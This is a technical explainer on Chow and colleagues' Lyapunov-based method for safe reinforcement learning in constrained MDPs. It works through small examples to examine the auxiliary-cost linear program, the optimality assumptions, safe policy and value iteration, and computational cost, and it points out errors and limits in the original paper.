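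Even so, a well-chosen L can be far less restrictive than a fixed rule. Chow and colleagues compare their method with two such rules, which in the original example give the following results:

- Dividing the budget evenly over time limits the expected harm at the next step to 0.4/2 = 0.2. This allows p = 0.2, at a task cost of 5.2.
- A rule from Gábor and Kalmár treats the future harm after every action as at least d0, even when no harm can follow. "Long" then counts as 0.4 and "short" as 1, so the total at S is p + 0.4(1 − p). This stays within the budget only if p = 0, at a task cost of 6.

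Chow and colleagues also tried both rules on a simulated 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, where the algorithms had access to the transition probabilities. The resulting policies were feasible but hardly better than the baseline.

Although the condition applies at every state, the budget applies only at the start, so some states can still be unsafe. In the original example, L(H) is at least 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.4. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter requirement, under which a state counts as safe only if the policy causes no harm from there on. Meeting this requirement at S means setting p = 0, which raises the task cost from 4.4 to 6.

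### What the proof assumes

The method needs a feasible policy to start from. Chow and colleagues suggest the policy that minimises expected harm, which an algorithm can find by solving an ordinary MDP with d as the quantity to minimise. If even that policy exceeds the budget, no policy is feasible. In the example, the harm-minimising policy always takes "long".

Each new policy then serves as the baseline for the next update. A feasible baseline always leads to a feasible policy, so if the first policy is safe, every later one is too. The Lagrangian method lacks this safety during training. In some experiments with unknown transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues instead started from a randomised policy, which need not be feasible. They report that once the algorithm found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe.

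The inequality must also hold at every state the new policy can reach, including those the baseline rarely visits. Suppose an algorithm wrongly uses L = (0.4, 0.5, 0). The condition at H fails because the harm there is 1 and the allowance is only 0.5. The condition at S becomes 0.5p ≤ 0.4, which permits p = 0.8. The expected harm is then 0.8, twice the budget, even though L(S) is within the budget.

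Finally, the algorithm must know the values in the inequality exactly. If the left side can exceed L(x) by up to η(x), the same proof gives a weaker bound:

D_π(x0) ≤ L(x0) + E[ Σ_t η(x_t) ],

where the expectation is over runs of the new policy. With the faulty L above, η(H) is 0.5 and the agent visits H with probability 0.8. The bound is 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.8, which is exactly the harm that occurs.

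Small errors can therefore add up over a long run. On the grid, a run can last 200 steps, and the usual budget is five visits to obstacles. An error of 0.01 at each step would raise the bound by up to two visits. So in their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues claim safety throughout training only when "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation".

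## How is the Lyapunov function constructed, and why does that take a linear program?

A feasible baseline usually leaves some of its budget unused. Chow and colleagues build a Lyapunov function by dividing this unused budget among the states, which lets the new policy take more risk than the baseline in states that receive a share. The best division depends on the optimal policy, which isn't known yet, so they use a linear program to choose a substitute. Every division that satisfies the program's constraints is safe, but the one the program selects can prevent any improvement.

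### Adding an auxiliary cost to the baseline's harm

Let ε(x) be an auxiliary cost that the agent pays at state x on top of the real harm d(x). Define L_ε(x) as the expected total of both costs when the agent starts at x and follows the baseline π_B. The Bellman equation for this combined cost is

L_ε(x) = ε(x) + T_{π_B,d}[L_ε](x).

The first Lyapunov condition, T_{π_B,d}[L_ε](x) ≤ L_ε(x), reduces to ε(x) ≥ 0. The second holds automatically, because no costs arise after the run ends. The third, L_ε(x0) ≤ d0, means that the expected total of ε over a baseline run is at most the unspent budget, d0 − D_{π_B}(x0).

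Every Lyapunov function L for the baseline has this form, with ε(x) = L(x) − T_{π_B,d}[L](x), so choosing L amounts to choosing ε.

In the earlier example, the agent goes from S to the hazard H with probability p and otherwise to the harmless state G. The baseline has p = 0.1 and the budget is 0.4, so 0.3 of the budget is unused. The function L = (0.4, 1, 0) puts all of the unused budget at S, so ε(S) = 0.3 and ε is zero elsewhere. The function L = (0.4, 2, 0) has ε(S) = 0.2 and ε(H) = 1. Setting ε(H) = 1 uses only 0.1 of the budget because the baseline visits H on a tenth of its runs.

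In terms of ε, a policy π passes the test at state x if

Σ_a [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) L_ε(x') ≤ ε(x).

The left side is the increase in the average allowance at the next state when the agent switches from π_B to π at x. If ε(x) = 0, the new policy is not allowed to increase this average.

### The auxiliary cost that the optimal policy needs

Lemma 1 of Chow and colleagues identifies the ε for which L_ε equals the optimal policy's constraint value, D_{π*}. The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal policy π*:

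D_{π*}(x) = d(x) + Σ_a π*(a|x) Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) D_{π*}(x').

Now replace π* with π_B on the right side and call the difference ε(x):

ε(x) = Σ_a [π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) D_{π*}(x').

This gives

D_{π*}(x) = d(x) + ε(x) + Σ_a π_B(a|x) Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) D_{π*}(x').

That is the Bellman equation for the baseline with per-step cost d + ε. It has only one solution, so L_ε = D_{π*}.

ε(x) is the extra future harm from using π* instead of π_B to choose the action at x, if the agent follows π* afterwards. In the example, the optimal policy has p = 0.4, so ε(S) = (0.4 − 0.1) · 1 + (0.6 − 0.9) · 0 = 0.3. The agent has no choice at H or G, so ε is zero there. The lemma therefore puts the whole unused budget at the state where the two policies differ.

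The appendix prints the formula for ε with the wrong sign, because it defines Δ as π_B − π* and then uses Δ where the derivation needs π* − π_B. With the printed sign, ε(S) would be −0.3 and L_ε(S) would be 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, but an expected harm cannot be negative. The matrix identity from which the paper derives the formula has the same error. The later theorems still hold, because they rely on the correct equation L_ε = D_{π*} and on a bound that is the same for ε and −ε.

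The lemma also describes L_ε as a Lyapunov function for the baseline, but this is true only if ε is never negative. In the two-decision problem, H is harmless but leads to a crash with probability q. If the baseline has p = 0.4 and q = 1, and the task costs make p = 1 and q = 0.4 optimal, then ε(S) = 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24, but ε(H) = (0.4 − 1) · 1 = −0.6. The equation L_ε = D_{π*} still holds, but the baseline fails the test at H, where its expected harm is 1 and the allowance is 0.4. In their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues restate the result with ε(x) ≥ 0. No non-negative ε works in this example, because no Lyapunov function for this baseline admits the optimal policy.

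Even when a suitable ε exists, the formula contains both π* and D_{π*}, and π* is the policy the algorithm is meant to find. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) likewise say in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* that finding an ε that admits the optimal policy is generally impossible without knowing that policy.

### An upper bound in place of the unknown cost

Chow and colleagues therefore bound ε(x) between −ε*(x) and ε*(x), where

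ε*(x) = 2 T̄ D_max D_TV(π*‖π_B)(x).

A run has at most T̄ steps and causes at most D_max of harm per step, so its total harm is at most T̄ D_max. D_TV is the total variation distance between π* and π_B at x, which is half the sum of |π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x)| over all actions. It is the amount of probability that must move between actions to turn one policy into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1.

In the example, T̄ = 2 and D_max = 1. At S, D_TV is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so ε*(S) = 2 · 2 · 1 · 0.3 = 1.2, four times the true value of ε(S). Using ε* as the auxiliary cost gives L_{ε*}(S) = 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3, which exceeds the budget of 0.4. The bound is therefore sometimes too large to yield a valid Lyapunov function, and it is also unknown because it contains π*.

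### The auxiliary-cost LP

The practical method drops ε* and looks for the "largest" auxiliary cost that the unspent budget can cover. Chow and colleagues reason that a larger ε admits more policies, which should improve the chance that the optimal policy is among them. They measure the size of ε by its sum over states, which gives the auxiliary-cost LP:

maximise Σ_x ε(x)

subject to Σ_x n(x) ε(x) ≤ d0 − D_{π_B}(x0), and ε(x) ≥ 0 at every state.

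The sums cover all states before the end of the run, and n(x) is the expected number of times the baseline visits x during a run. The problem is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are both linear in the unknowns ε(x).

The paper writes the visit counts n(x) in matrix form. Let P_B be the matrix whose entry in row x and column x' is the probability that the baseline moves from x to x' in one step. The entries of P_B² are the probabilities for two steps, and so on. Adding the probabilities for every number of steps gives the expected visits:

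I + P_B + P_B² + … = (I − P_B)^{-1},

where I is the identity matrix. The row for x0 contains the numbers n(x). To select it, the paper multiplies by 1(x0)ᵀ, a row vector with a one at the start state and zeros elsewhere. In the example, this row is (1, 0.1, 0.9): the baseline always visits S, visits H with probability 0.1, and visits G with probability 0.9.

When the baseline changes, the visit counts and the unused budget change too, so the algorithm has to solve the LP again. Reusing an old ε can be unsafe. Suppose the agent uses ε(S) = 0.3 to raise p from 0.1 to 0.4. The new baseline already uses the whole budget, and another 0.3 would raise L(S) to 0.7. Reusing the old function L would be safe, since the new policy passes its test. But exactly the same policies would pass as before, so the algorithm could never move unused budget to a state where it would now be more useful.

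### Where the LP puts the unspent budget

This LP has a solution in closed form. One unit of ε(x) always adds one to the objective but uses n(x) of the budget. The cheapest way to make the sum large is to put everything at the state with the fewest expected visits. Chow and colleagues derive the same result from the fact that a linear program attains its maximum at a corner. If x_min is the least-visited state, then

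ε(x_min) = (d0 − D_{π_B}(x0)) / n(x_min),

and ε is zero everywhere else.

In the example, the least-visited state is H, so ε(H) = 0.3/0.1 = 3. This raises L(H) from 1 to 4, while L(S) is 0.4 and L(G) is 0. The condition at S becomes 4p ≤ 0.4, or p ≤ 0.1, so the agent cannot improve on the baseline at all. Other ways of dividing the same unspent budget work better:

| Choice of ε | ε(S), ε(H), ε(G) | Sum of ε | L(S), L(H), L(G) | Largest p | Task cost |
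|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of the LP | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 0.4, 4, 0 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Same amount everywhere | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.4, 1.15, 0.15 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Everything at the start | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.4, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The closed form comes from the paper, but this example does not. The row with the largest sum of ε allows the least improvement, and the row with the smallest sum allows the optimal policy.

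Repeating the update doesn't help, because the algorithm keeps p = 0.1 and so solves the same LP again. The same happens for any baseline probability p_B above zero and up to 0.4. Putting the unused budget at H gives L(H) = 0.4/p_B, so the condition at S is p ≤ p_B.

The LP includes neither the task cost nor the actions that the baseline leaves unused, so its solution does not depend on where the agent has a useful decision to make. Extra allowance at H does not help, because the agent has no choice there. It also makes matters worse at S, where it makes the route to H look four times as harmful as it is.

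For convergence, Chow and colleagues add a strictly concave term, such as a small entropy term, to the objective. In the conference version, they explain that it mainly serves to break ties. In the example, a small enough term still leaves nearly all of the unspent budget at H.

### Does a larger auxiliary cost admit more policies?

The table undermines the argument for maximising the sum of ε. Even raising ε in one state without lowering it in any other can admit fewer policies. For example, setting ε(S) = 0.2 and ε to zero elsewhere gives L = (0.3, 1, 0), which allows p up to 0.3. Raising ε(H) from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest unchanged gives L = (0.4, 2, 0), which allows p only up to 0.2. Both choices fit within the unspent budget of 0.3.

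Raising ε(x) relaxes the condition at x, but it also raises L at x and at every state from which the baseline can reach x. The higher L tightens the condition wherever the new policy would send the agent to those states more often than the baseline does. Chow and colleagues' argument includes only the relaxation at x.

Safety doesn't depend on this argument, so a poor choice of ε only costs performance.

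### States the baseline never visits

If the baseline never visits some state x, n(x) is zero, so ε(x) can increase without limit and use none of the budget. The LP then has no maximum, and the closed form divides by zero. Chow and colleagues write that the LP always has a solution when the baseline is feasible, because ε = 0 satisfies the constraints, but that doesn't guarantee that a largest ε exists.

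In the example, the harm-minimising policy, suggested as a starting baseline, never visits H, so the LP can make ε(H) arbitrarily large. As L(H) grows, the largest p that passes the test at S falls towards zero.

Rarely visited states cause a milder version of the same problem. Chow and colleagues' grid moves the agent to a random neighbour on 5% of steps. Suppose the four neighbours are equally likely, and the baseline reaches some cell only after three particular wrong moves in a row. The chance of those three moves is (0.05/4)³, about two in a million. If one unit of budget were unspent and no other cell were less likely, the LP would assign that cell an auxiliary cost of about half a million.

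The assumption that every run ends within T̄ steps makes unvisited states hard to avoid. In the published reviews of Chow and colleagues' paper, one reviewer points out that if this limit holds for every stationary policy, the agent can visit each state at most once per run. If it could return to a state once, it could do so any number of times, and no fixed limit would hold. The start state is then visited exactly once, the maximum for any state, so the LP assigns budget to it last.

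The reviewer adds that the experiments do not seem to satisfy the assumption. Adding a clock to the state can make the grid's 200-step limit fit, but it turns 625 cells into 125,000 combinations of cell and time. Many of these have zero visits. For example, an agent starting in one corner needs at least 48 moves to reach the opposite one. Combinations that no policy can reach can be deleted without harm, but those that only the baseline avoids have to stay, because the new policy may reach them and the safety proof depends on the inequality holding there.

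### Using the same auxiliary cost everywhere

Chow and colleagues also consider the LP with ε restricted to a single constant. The unspent budget then has to cover that constant at each step of a run, so the largest value is

ε = (d0 − D_{π_B}(x0)) / E[T*],

where E[T*] is the expected length of a baseline run. Since every run takes at least one step, the division is always possible. If E[T*] is expensive to compute, they suggest using T̄ instead. This is safe but leaves some budget unspent. If the baseline takes 40 steps on average and T̄ is 200, for instance, ε is only a fifth of what it could be.

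In the three-state example, every run has two steps, so ε = 0.15. This raises p from 0.1 to 0.25 and leaves 0.15 of the budget unused. In the next update, ε is therefore 0.075 and p rises to 0.325. Each update halves the distance to the optimal value of 0.4, so after five updates p is about 0.39.

A constant also helps when the agent has more than one decision to make. In the two-decision problem, a baseline of p = q = 0.5 has an expected harm of 0.25, which leaves 0.15 of the 0.4 budget unused. The baseline visits S once, H and G half the time each, and the crash a quarter of the time, for a total of 2.25 expected visits. The unrestricted LP puts all of the unused budget at the crash, which keeps both p and q at 0.5. The constant is 0.15/2.25, or about 0.067, and it allows p = 0.625 and q = 0.5625 together. Their combined harm is about 0.35, which is within the budget.

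With discounting, the expected run length becomes 1/(1 − γ), so

ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D_{π_B}(x0)).

For example, if γ = 0.99 and the unspent budget is 10, ε is 0.1. Chow and colleagues use this formula in their 2019 paper. Sikchi and colleagues use it too, and repeat the claim that a larger ε admits more policies. The claim is correct here because a constant ε raises L by the same amount, ε/(1 − γ), at every state, which relaxes each condition without changing how actions compare. One can also replace L with the baseline's own constraint value when comparing actions, which avoids learning a separate function.

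Without discounting, the claim can fail even for a constant ε, because L grows with the number of steps left in the run. Suppose the baseline always takes a one-step shortcut that causes 0.1 of harm, and the alternative is a harmless detour of ten steps. With ε = 0.05, the allowance is 0.15 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the detour. The increase of 0.35 exceeds ε, so the agent is not allowed to switch to the detour, even though it is safer. With ε = 0.01, the allowances are 0.11 and 0.1, so the agent is allowed to switch.

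### When the method can reach the optimal policy

Two theorems give conditions under which a Lyapunov function admits an optimal policy. Both use ε*, the bound that contains the unknown optimal policy, rather than the solution of the LP. They rest on Assumption 1, which requires the baseline to be close to the optimal policy:

max_x ε*(x) ≤ D_max · min{ (d0 − D_{π_B}(x0)) / (T̄ D_max), (T̄ D_max − D̄) / (T̄ D_max + D̄) }.

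D̄ is the largest expected harm that any policy can cause from any state. The first term in the braces keeps L_{ε*} within the budget at the start, because a run has at most T̄ steps and the auxiliary costs therefore add up to no more than the unspent budget. The second term ensures that the optimal policy passes the test. Moving from π_B to π* can raise the average allowance at the next state, and the limit on the distance between the policies keeps this increase small enough for ε* to cover it.

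**Theorem 1.** If Assumption 1 holds, L_{ε*} is a Lyapunov function for the baseline, and an optimal policy is among its L-induced policies.

**Theorem 2.** If Assumption 1 holds, dynamic programming can find an optimal policy while considering only policies that pass the test.

The second theorem uses a "safe" Bellman operator, which maps a function V to

T[V](x) = min T_{π,c}[V](x),

where the minimum is over the action probabilities at x that pass the test for L_{ε*}. Exactly one function V* satisfies T[V*] = V*, and its value at x0 is the lowest task cost of any feasible policy. The policy that attains the minimum at every state has this cost. It cannot cost less than the feasible optimum because it is itself feasible, and it cannot cost more because π* is among the policies that the operator considers. Chow and colleagues call this the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs with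 Bellman's principle of optimality, which lets an algorithm solve a problem one state at a time.

Assumption 1 is hard to check, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on the distance to an unknown policy. One reviewer of their paper calls it "not verifiable computationally". In *SCPO*, Mhamed and Gu (2023) similarly object that an initial feasible policy can converge to the optimal one only "under strict restrictions".

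On the grid, where runs last 200 steps and the budget is five, the first term requires D_TV ≤ 5/(2 · 200²), or 1/16,000, at every state, even if the baseline causes no harm. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions at even one state have a distance of 1 there, so they fail this requirement.

### Why Assumption 1 fails when the budget matters

In the three-state example, the optimal policy is the only baseline that satisfies Assumption 1. For a baseline with probability p_B, the distance to the optimal policy at S is 0.4 − p_B, so ε*(S) is 4(0.4 − p_B). The unspent budget is also 0.4 − p_B, and the first term allows ε*(S) to be at most half of that. Since ε*(S) is eight times this limit, the assumption holds only if p_B = 0.4.

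The same problem arises in general:

1. The differences π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x) add up to zero over the actions. Their positive part adds up to D_TV and their negative part to −D_TV. The formula for ε(x) multiplies each difference by an expected future harm between 0 and T̄ D_max. Hence ε(x) ≤ D_TV T̄ D_max, which is half of ε*(x).
2. By Lemma 1, D_{π*}(x0) − D_{π_B}(x0) is the expected total of ε over a baseline run. It is therefore at most T̄ times the largest ε(x), or half of T̄ times the largest ε*(x).
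3. Assumption 1 requires T̄ times the largest ε*(x) to be at most the unspent budget. It follows that D_{π*}(x0) − D_{π_B}(x0) ≤ ½(d0 − D_{π_B}(x0)).

The optimal policy can therefore use at most half of the budget that the baseline leaves unspent. If the optimal policy uses the entire budget, the baseline must leave nothing unspent. Under Assumption 1, ε* is then zero everywhere, so the baseline is already optimal.

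The other possibility is that the optimal policy π* stays strictly below the budget. The budget then makes no difference to the lowest achievable task cost, because if some unsafe policy had a lower task cost, the agent could follow it on a small fraction of runs and π* on the rest, lowering the average task cost without exceeding the budget. Assumption 1 can therefore hold for a baseline that isn't yet optimal only when the lowest task cost is the same with or without the budget.

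For example, if the budget in the three-state problem rises to 1.35, the best choice is p = 1, because no policy can cause more than one unit of harm. A baseline with p = 0.95 satisfies Assumption 1 because ε*(S) is 0.2 and the two limits are 0.2 and about 0.33.

This argument does not appear in the paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions. The conference version by Chow and colleagues states the assumption and both theorems in the same form, so the conclusion applies there too. It also applies to the discounted version in the 2019 paper, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T̄. The theorems are correct as stated, but they don't cover the problems where one would want a safety budget.

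Chow and colleagues say that their practical algorithms have no guarantee of optimality, though they often find near-optimal policies in experiments. They justify recomputing L after each update by arguing that once the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy, Theorem 1 ensures that the next set of L-induced policies contains one. But the theorem is about L_{ε*}, and the algorithms use the function from the LP. Also, when the budget binds, moving the baseline closer to an optimal policy doesn't satisfy Assumption 1, because the unspent budget shrinks with the distance. In the three-state example, the constant auxiliary cost brings p arbitrarily close to 0.4, yet ε*(S) is still eight times too large after every update.

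## Which linear programs does each iteration solve, and what do they cost?

Policy iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP with known transition probabilities. It alternates between evaluation, which computes the values of the current policy, and improvement, which uses those values to choose better actions. Chow and colleagues turn it into safe policy iteration by adding linear programs to both steps. Each iteration solves one auxiliary-cost LP during evaluation and a policy-update LP for every state during improvement, so nearly all the linear programs are policy updates.

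### One iteration of safe policy iteration

Each iteration starts from a feasible baseline π_B.

1. Compute the baseline's constraint value D, its task cost C and its expected visit counts n.
2. Solve the auxiliary-cost LP for ε and compute L.
3. Solve the policy-update LP at each state.
4. Make the resulting policy the next baseline.

Step 1 solves three linear systems. If P_B is the baseline's transition matrix, D solves (I − P_B)D = d. C solves the same equation with the baseline's average task cost in place of d. The visit counts n solve the transposed equation, (I − P_B)ᵀn = 1(x0). A computer can factorise I − P_B once and reuse the result for all three.

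Step 2 needs no LP solver because ε can be computed in closed form from the visit counts. L then comes from solving the equation for D again with d + ε on the right-hand side.

For step 3, let Q(x, a) be the expected task cost of taking action a at x and following the baseline afterwards. Let W(x, a) = Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) L(x') be the average allowance at the next state. The policy-update LP at x is

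minimise Σ_a π(a|x) Q(x, a)

subject to Σ_a π(a|x) W(x, a) ≤ L(x) − d(x), Σ_a π(a|x) = 1, and π(a|x) ≥ 0.

The agent would take the action with the lowest Q if the first condition did not apply, but under that condition randomising over actions can be better. *DOPE* (2021), a paper on safe exploration, notes that standard dynamic programming therefore does not apply directly to CMDPs.

In the three-state example, where the agent goes from S to the hazard H with probability p, the first constant auxiliary cost is 0.15. The LP at S then minimises 2p + 6(1 − p) subject to 1.15p + 0.15(1 − p) ≤ 0.4. The solution is p = 0.25, and the next iteration starts from this policy.

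| Updates so far | p | Task cost | Unspent budget | Next ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 0.3625 | 4.55 | 0.0375 | 0.01875 |

The unspent budget halves with each iteration because half of it goes to S and the other half to states where the agent has nothing to decide. It shrinks more slowly when runs are longer. If each route took 40 steps and the agent still had a choice only at S, each iteration would use a fortieth of the unspent budget, and halving it would take 28 iterations.

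### Which linear program belongs to evaluation?

Summaries of the method often mention only one of its two kinds of linear program (LP). Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) write in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* that the method "requires solving a Linear Program (LP) at every step of policy evaluation". This describes at most the auxiliary-cost LP, which the algorithm needs once per evaluation and can solve with a formula. The LPs whose number grows with the number of states are solved during policy improvement. Chow and colleagues (2019) themselves place the policy-update LP "at each policy improvement step".

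Satija and colleagues add that heuristics can replace the LP, but that doing so loses theoretical guarantees. However, a constant ε keeps the safety guarantee, and neither version of the LP guarantees optimality.

Their method avoids the auxiliary-cost LP, but its improvement step still solves a linear program at each state, with a different safety condition. They report that their deep-learning versions take almost the same computing time as the Lyapunov ones. That comparison cannot show how long the auxiliary-cost LP takes, because the Lyapunov versions also use the constant.

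### What the updates guarantee

Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues gives safe policy iteration three properties:

- **Feasibility.** If the current policy is feasible, so is the next one.
- **Monotone improvement.** The next policy's task cost is no higher than the current one's, from any state.
- **Convergence.** The policies converge if the auxiliary-cost LP has an added strictly concave term and the policy update an added strictly convex one.

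Feasibility follows from the safety proof for L-induced policies, and improvement has a similar proof. The baseline π_B satisfies the constraints built from it, so the update can always keep it, and the new policy π satisfies T_{π,c}[C_{π_B}](x) ≤ C_{π_B}(x) at every state. Applying T_{π,c} repeatedly gives C_π(x) ≤ C_{π_B}(x).

Task costs that keep falling but never go below zero must converge. The policies might still alternate between equally good choices, but the extra terms prevent this by making each solution unique.

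The extra term in the policy update can break the second property, because the update then minimises the task cost plus that term. Suppose the budget in the three-state example is 1 and the baseline always goes to H, at a task cost of 2. Adding the entropy term Σ_a π(a|x) log π(a|x) to the objective lowers p to about 0.98 and raises the task cost to 2.07. A smaller weight on the term reduces the increase. The paper's convergence proof relies on monotone improvement but does not address this problem.

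None of the three properties implies that the final policy is optimal. In the two-decision problem, the agent enters H with probability p and then crashes with probability q, so its expected harm is pq. Suppose avoiding H adds 10 to the task cost, and entering H but avoiding the crash adds 1. The expected task cost is then 10(1 − p) + p(1 − q). With a harm budget of 0.4, the best policy is p = 1 and q = 0.4, which has an expected task cost of 0.6.

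A baseline of p = 0.4 and q = 1 has a cost of 6 and uses the whole budget, so ε is zero everywhere. At H, q = 1 minimises the cost and passes the test. At S, a higher p would lower the cost, but the allowance at H is a full unit of harm, so p cannot exceed 0.4. The update therefore returns the baseline, and the algorithm stays at ten times the optimal cost.

Starting from p = q = 0 works much better. With a constant ε, the first update gives p = 1 and q = 1/6, and later updates move q toward 0.4. A cautious start leaves the budget for the algorithm to allocate, but the algorithm can get stuck if the baseline has already used the budget in the wrong place.

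The appendix also gives a formula for how far the final policy can be from optimal. It subtracts the starting policy's task cost from the largest possible total cost, which makes sense only if C is a reward. If the starting policy incurs the maximum cost at every step, the formula gives a gap of zero, no matter how much lower the costs of other policies are.

### Safe value iteration

Safe value iteration does not evaluate the task cost of each policy in full. It keeps a running estimate Q_k and applies one Bellman step per iteration:

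Q_{k+1}(x, a) = c(x, a) + Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) min_π Σ_{a'} π(a'|x') Q_k(x', a').

The minimum is over action probabilities that pass the current test at x'. Finding it requires solving the policy-update LP with Q_k in place of the true costs, so there is still one LP per state. The algorithm then recomputes L for the minimising policy. This requires the policy's constraint value and visit counts, so the algorithm skips only the task-cost evaluation.

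Proposition 2 covers feasibility and convergence for this algorithm but not monotone improvement, which can fail in the three-state example. If Q_0 is zero everywhere, the estimates for the two actions at S are equal in the first two iterations, because the costs at H and G have not yet reached S. The agent can break these ties by setting p to 0, which raises the task cost from 5.6 to 6. The policy remains safe because safety depends on L, not on the estimates of the task cost.

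### Solving a policy update without an LP solver

Each policy-update LP is very small. Besides keeping the probabilities non-negative, it has only two constraints: the probabilities must add up to one, and their average allowance must stay within the limit. A corner solution therefore has at most two non-zero probabilities, so the agent never needs to mix more than two actions at a state.

We can find these actions by putting a price λ ≥ 0 on the allowance and choosing the action with the lowest Q + λW. This argument is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the form of the LP. Take a state with four actions, where the average allowance may be at most 0.4:

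| Action | Task cost Q | Allowance W | Q + 10W | Q + 15W | Q + 20W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 11.5 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 0.3 | 11 | 12.5 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 9 | 11.5 | 14 |
| D | 2 | 0.9 | 11 | 15.5 | 20 |

The choice is D at λ = 0 and C at λ = 10, and both have allowances above the limit. At λ = 20 the choice is A, which is well within the limit. The switch from C to A happens at λ = 15. Choosing A a quarter of the time and C the rest gives an average allowance of exactly 0.4 and an average task cost of 5.5. The best single action within the limit is B, which has a task cost of 8.

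A bisection search finds the switching price, and each trial price requires one pass through the actions. With only four actions, checking all six pairs would be just as easy. The price resembles the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, but each state has its own. The search also finishes before the agent acts, so the agent never runs a policy with the wrong price.

Chow and colleagues describe a smoothed version of this search for problems with many actions. With an entropy term of weight τ, the action probabilities at x are proportional to

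exp(−[Q(x, a) + λW(x, a)]/τ),

and a binary search finds the λ at which the average allowance equals the limit. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, no search is needed. The appendix prints the equation for λ with a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so it sets a sum of non-negative terms to zero. Smoothing gives every action some probability, which raises the task cost, but the policy still meets the safety condition. As τ shrinks to zero, the task cost approaches that of the exact solution.

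### One linear program for the whole problem

The single larger linear program that solves a CMDP with known transition probabilities does not need a baseline. Its unknowns are the expected numbers of times ρ(x, a) that the agent takes action a in state x, called occupation measures. The occupation-measure LP is

minimise Σ_{x,a} ρ(x, a) c(x, a)

subject to Σ_a ρ(x, a) = 1{x = x0} + Σ_{x',a} ρ(x', a) P(x|x', a) at every state x,

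Σ_{x,a} ρ(x, a) d(x) ≤ d0, and ρ(x, a) ≥ 0.

The equations require the visits to each state to equal the arrivals, counting the start of the run as one arrival at x0. Every policy's visits satisfy these equations, and any solution ρ gives a policy that takes action a in state x with probability ρ(x, a)/Σ_a ρ(x, a).

In the three-state example, the agent takes "short" ρ_short times and "long" ρ_long times on average. These numbers sum to one and equal the average visits to H and G, respectively. The LP minimises 1 + ρ_short + 5ρ_long subject to ρ_short ≤ 0.4. Solving it gives p = 0.4 directly, whereas safe policy iteration with a constant ε only approaches that value.

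Counting visits also makes the two-decision problem linear, because the product pq is the expected number of crashes, a single unknown in this LP. Solving the LP therefore gives p = 1 and q = 0.4 directly and cannot get stuck at p = 0.4 and q = 1.

A corner solution of this LP randomises in at most one state, because each visited state contributes one equation and has at least one non-zero unknown, and the budget constraint allows only one more. The Lyapunov update has a separate safety condition at each state, so it may randomise in every state.

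Chow and colleagues count 2|X||A| + 1 constraints in the occupation-measure LP, where |X| is the number of non-terminal states and |A| the number of actions. The program as they define it has |X||A| + |X| + 1 constraints, made up of |X||A| non-negativity constraints, |X| equations and one budget constraint. The difference does not change how the required computation grows with the size of the problem.

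They also write that it is unclear how to extend this LP to problems with unknown transition probabilities. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes later LP methods that do this by using estimated probabilities. One of them satisfies the constraint in every episode, and the shortfall in its total reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

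### Operation counts

Each policy-update LP has |A| unknowns and |A| + 2 constraints. Chow and colleagues give the complexity of solving all of them as O(|X||A|²(|A| + 2)) per iteration, where O means "up to a constant factor". They give the complexity of the occupation-measure LP as O(|X|³|A|³). The computation for the updates grows in proportion to the number of states, while that for the single occupation-measure LP grows with the cube of that number. However, the updates have to be repeated, and each iteration also involves other computation.

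The paper gives the total computational complexity of the safe algorithms as O(K|X||A|³ + K|X|²|A|²), where K is the number of iterations. For large state spaces, the second term dominates, and its ratio to the complexity of the single LP is K/(|X||A|). The safe algorithms should therefore need less computation than the single LP if they converge in far fewer than |X||A| iterations.

Chow and colleagues say that this holds in practice, but their worst-case bound for safe policy iteration, K = O(|X||A| T̄ log T̄), allows more iterations than that. The bound also comes from work on ordinary policy iteration, where the set of permitted policies is fixed, whereas in safe policy iteration the set changes with every update. In the three-state example with a constant ε, the algorithm never reaches the optimum exactly.

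The formula for the total also omits T̄, although evaluating a policy takes O(T̄|X|²) operations according to the paper. On the 25-by-25 grid, with 625 states, four actions and T̄ = 200, the formulas give about 60,000 operations per iteration for all the updates and 78 million for one evaluation. Most transition probabilities on a grid are zero, and skipping them would reduce the evaluation to well under a million operations, but it would still take more computation than the linear programs.

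### Running times on a larger grid

Chow and colleagues timed their algorithms on a 60-by-60 grid and solved the policy updates with SciPy's linprog, a general-purpose LP solver. One round of updates over all the states took about 25 seconds. The totals for the safe algorithms in the table are this time multiplied by the number of iterations.

| Method | Iterations | Linear programs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
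| Safe policy iteration | 60 | 216,000 small ones | about 1,500 s |
| Safe value iteration | 200 | 720,000 small ones | about 5,000 s |
| Occupation-measure LP | – | 1 large one | over 9,500 s |

Safe policy iteration was therefore about six times as fast as the single LP, and safe value iteration about twice as fast. The 25 seconds may cover only the policy updates, in which case evaluation would add to both totals. The single LP also returned an optimal policy, which the other two methods do not guarantee.

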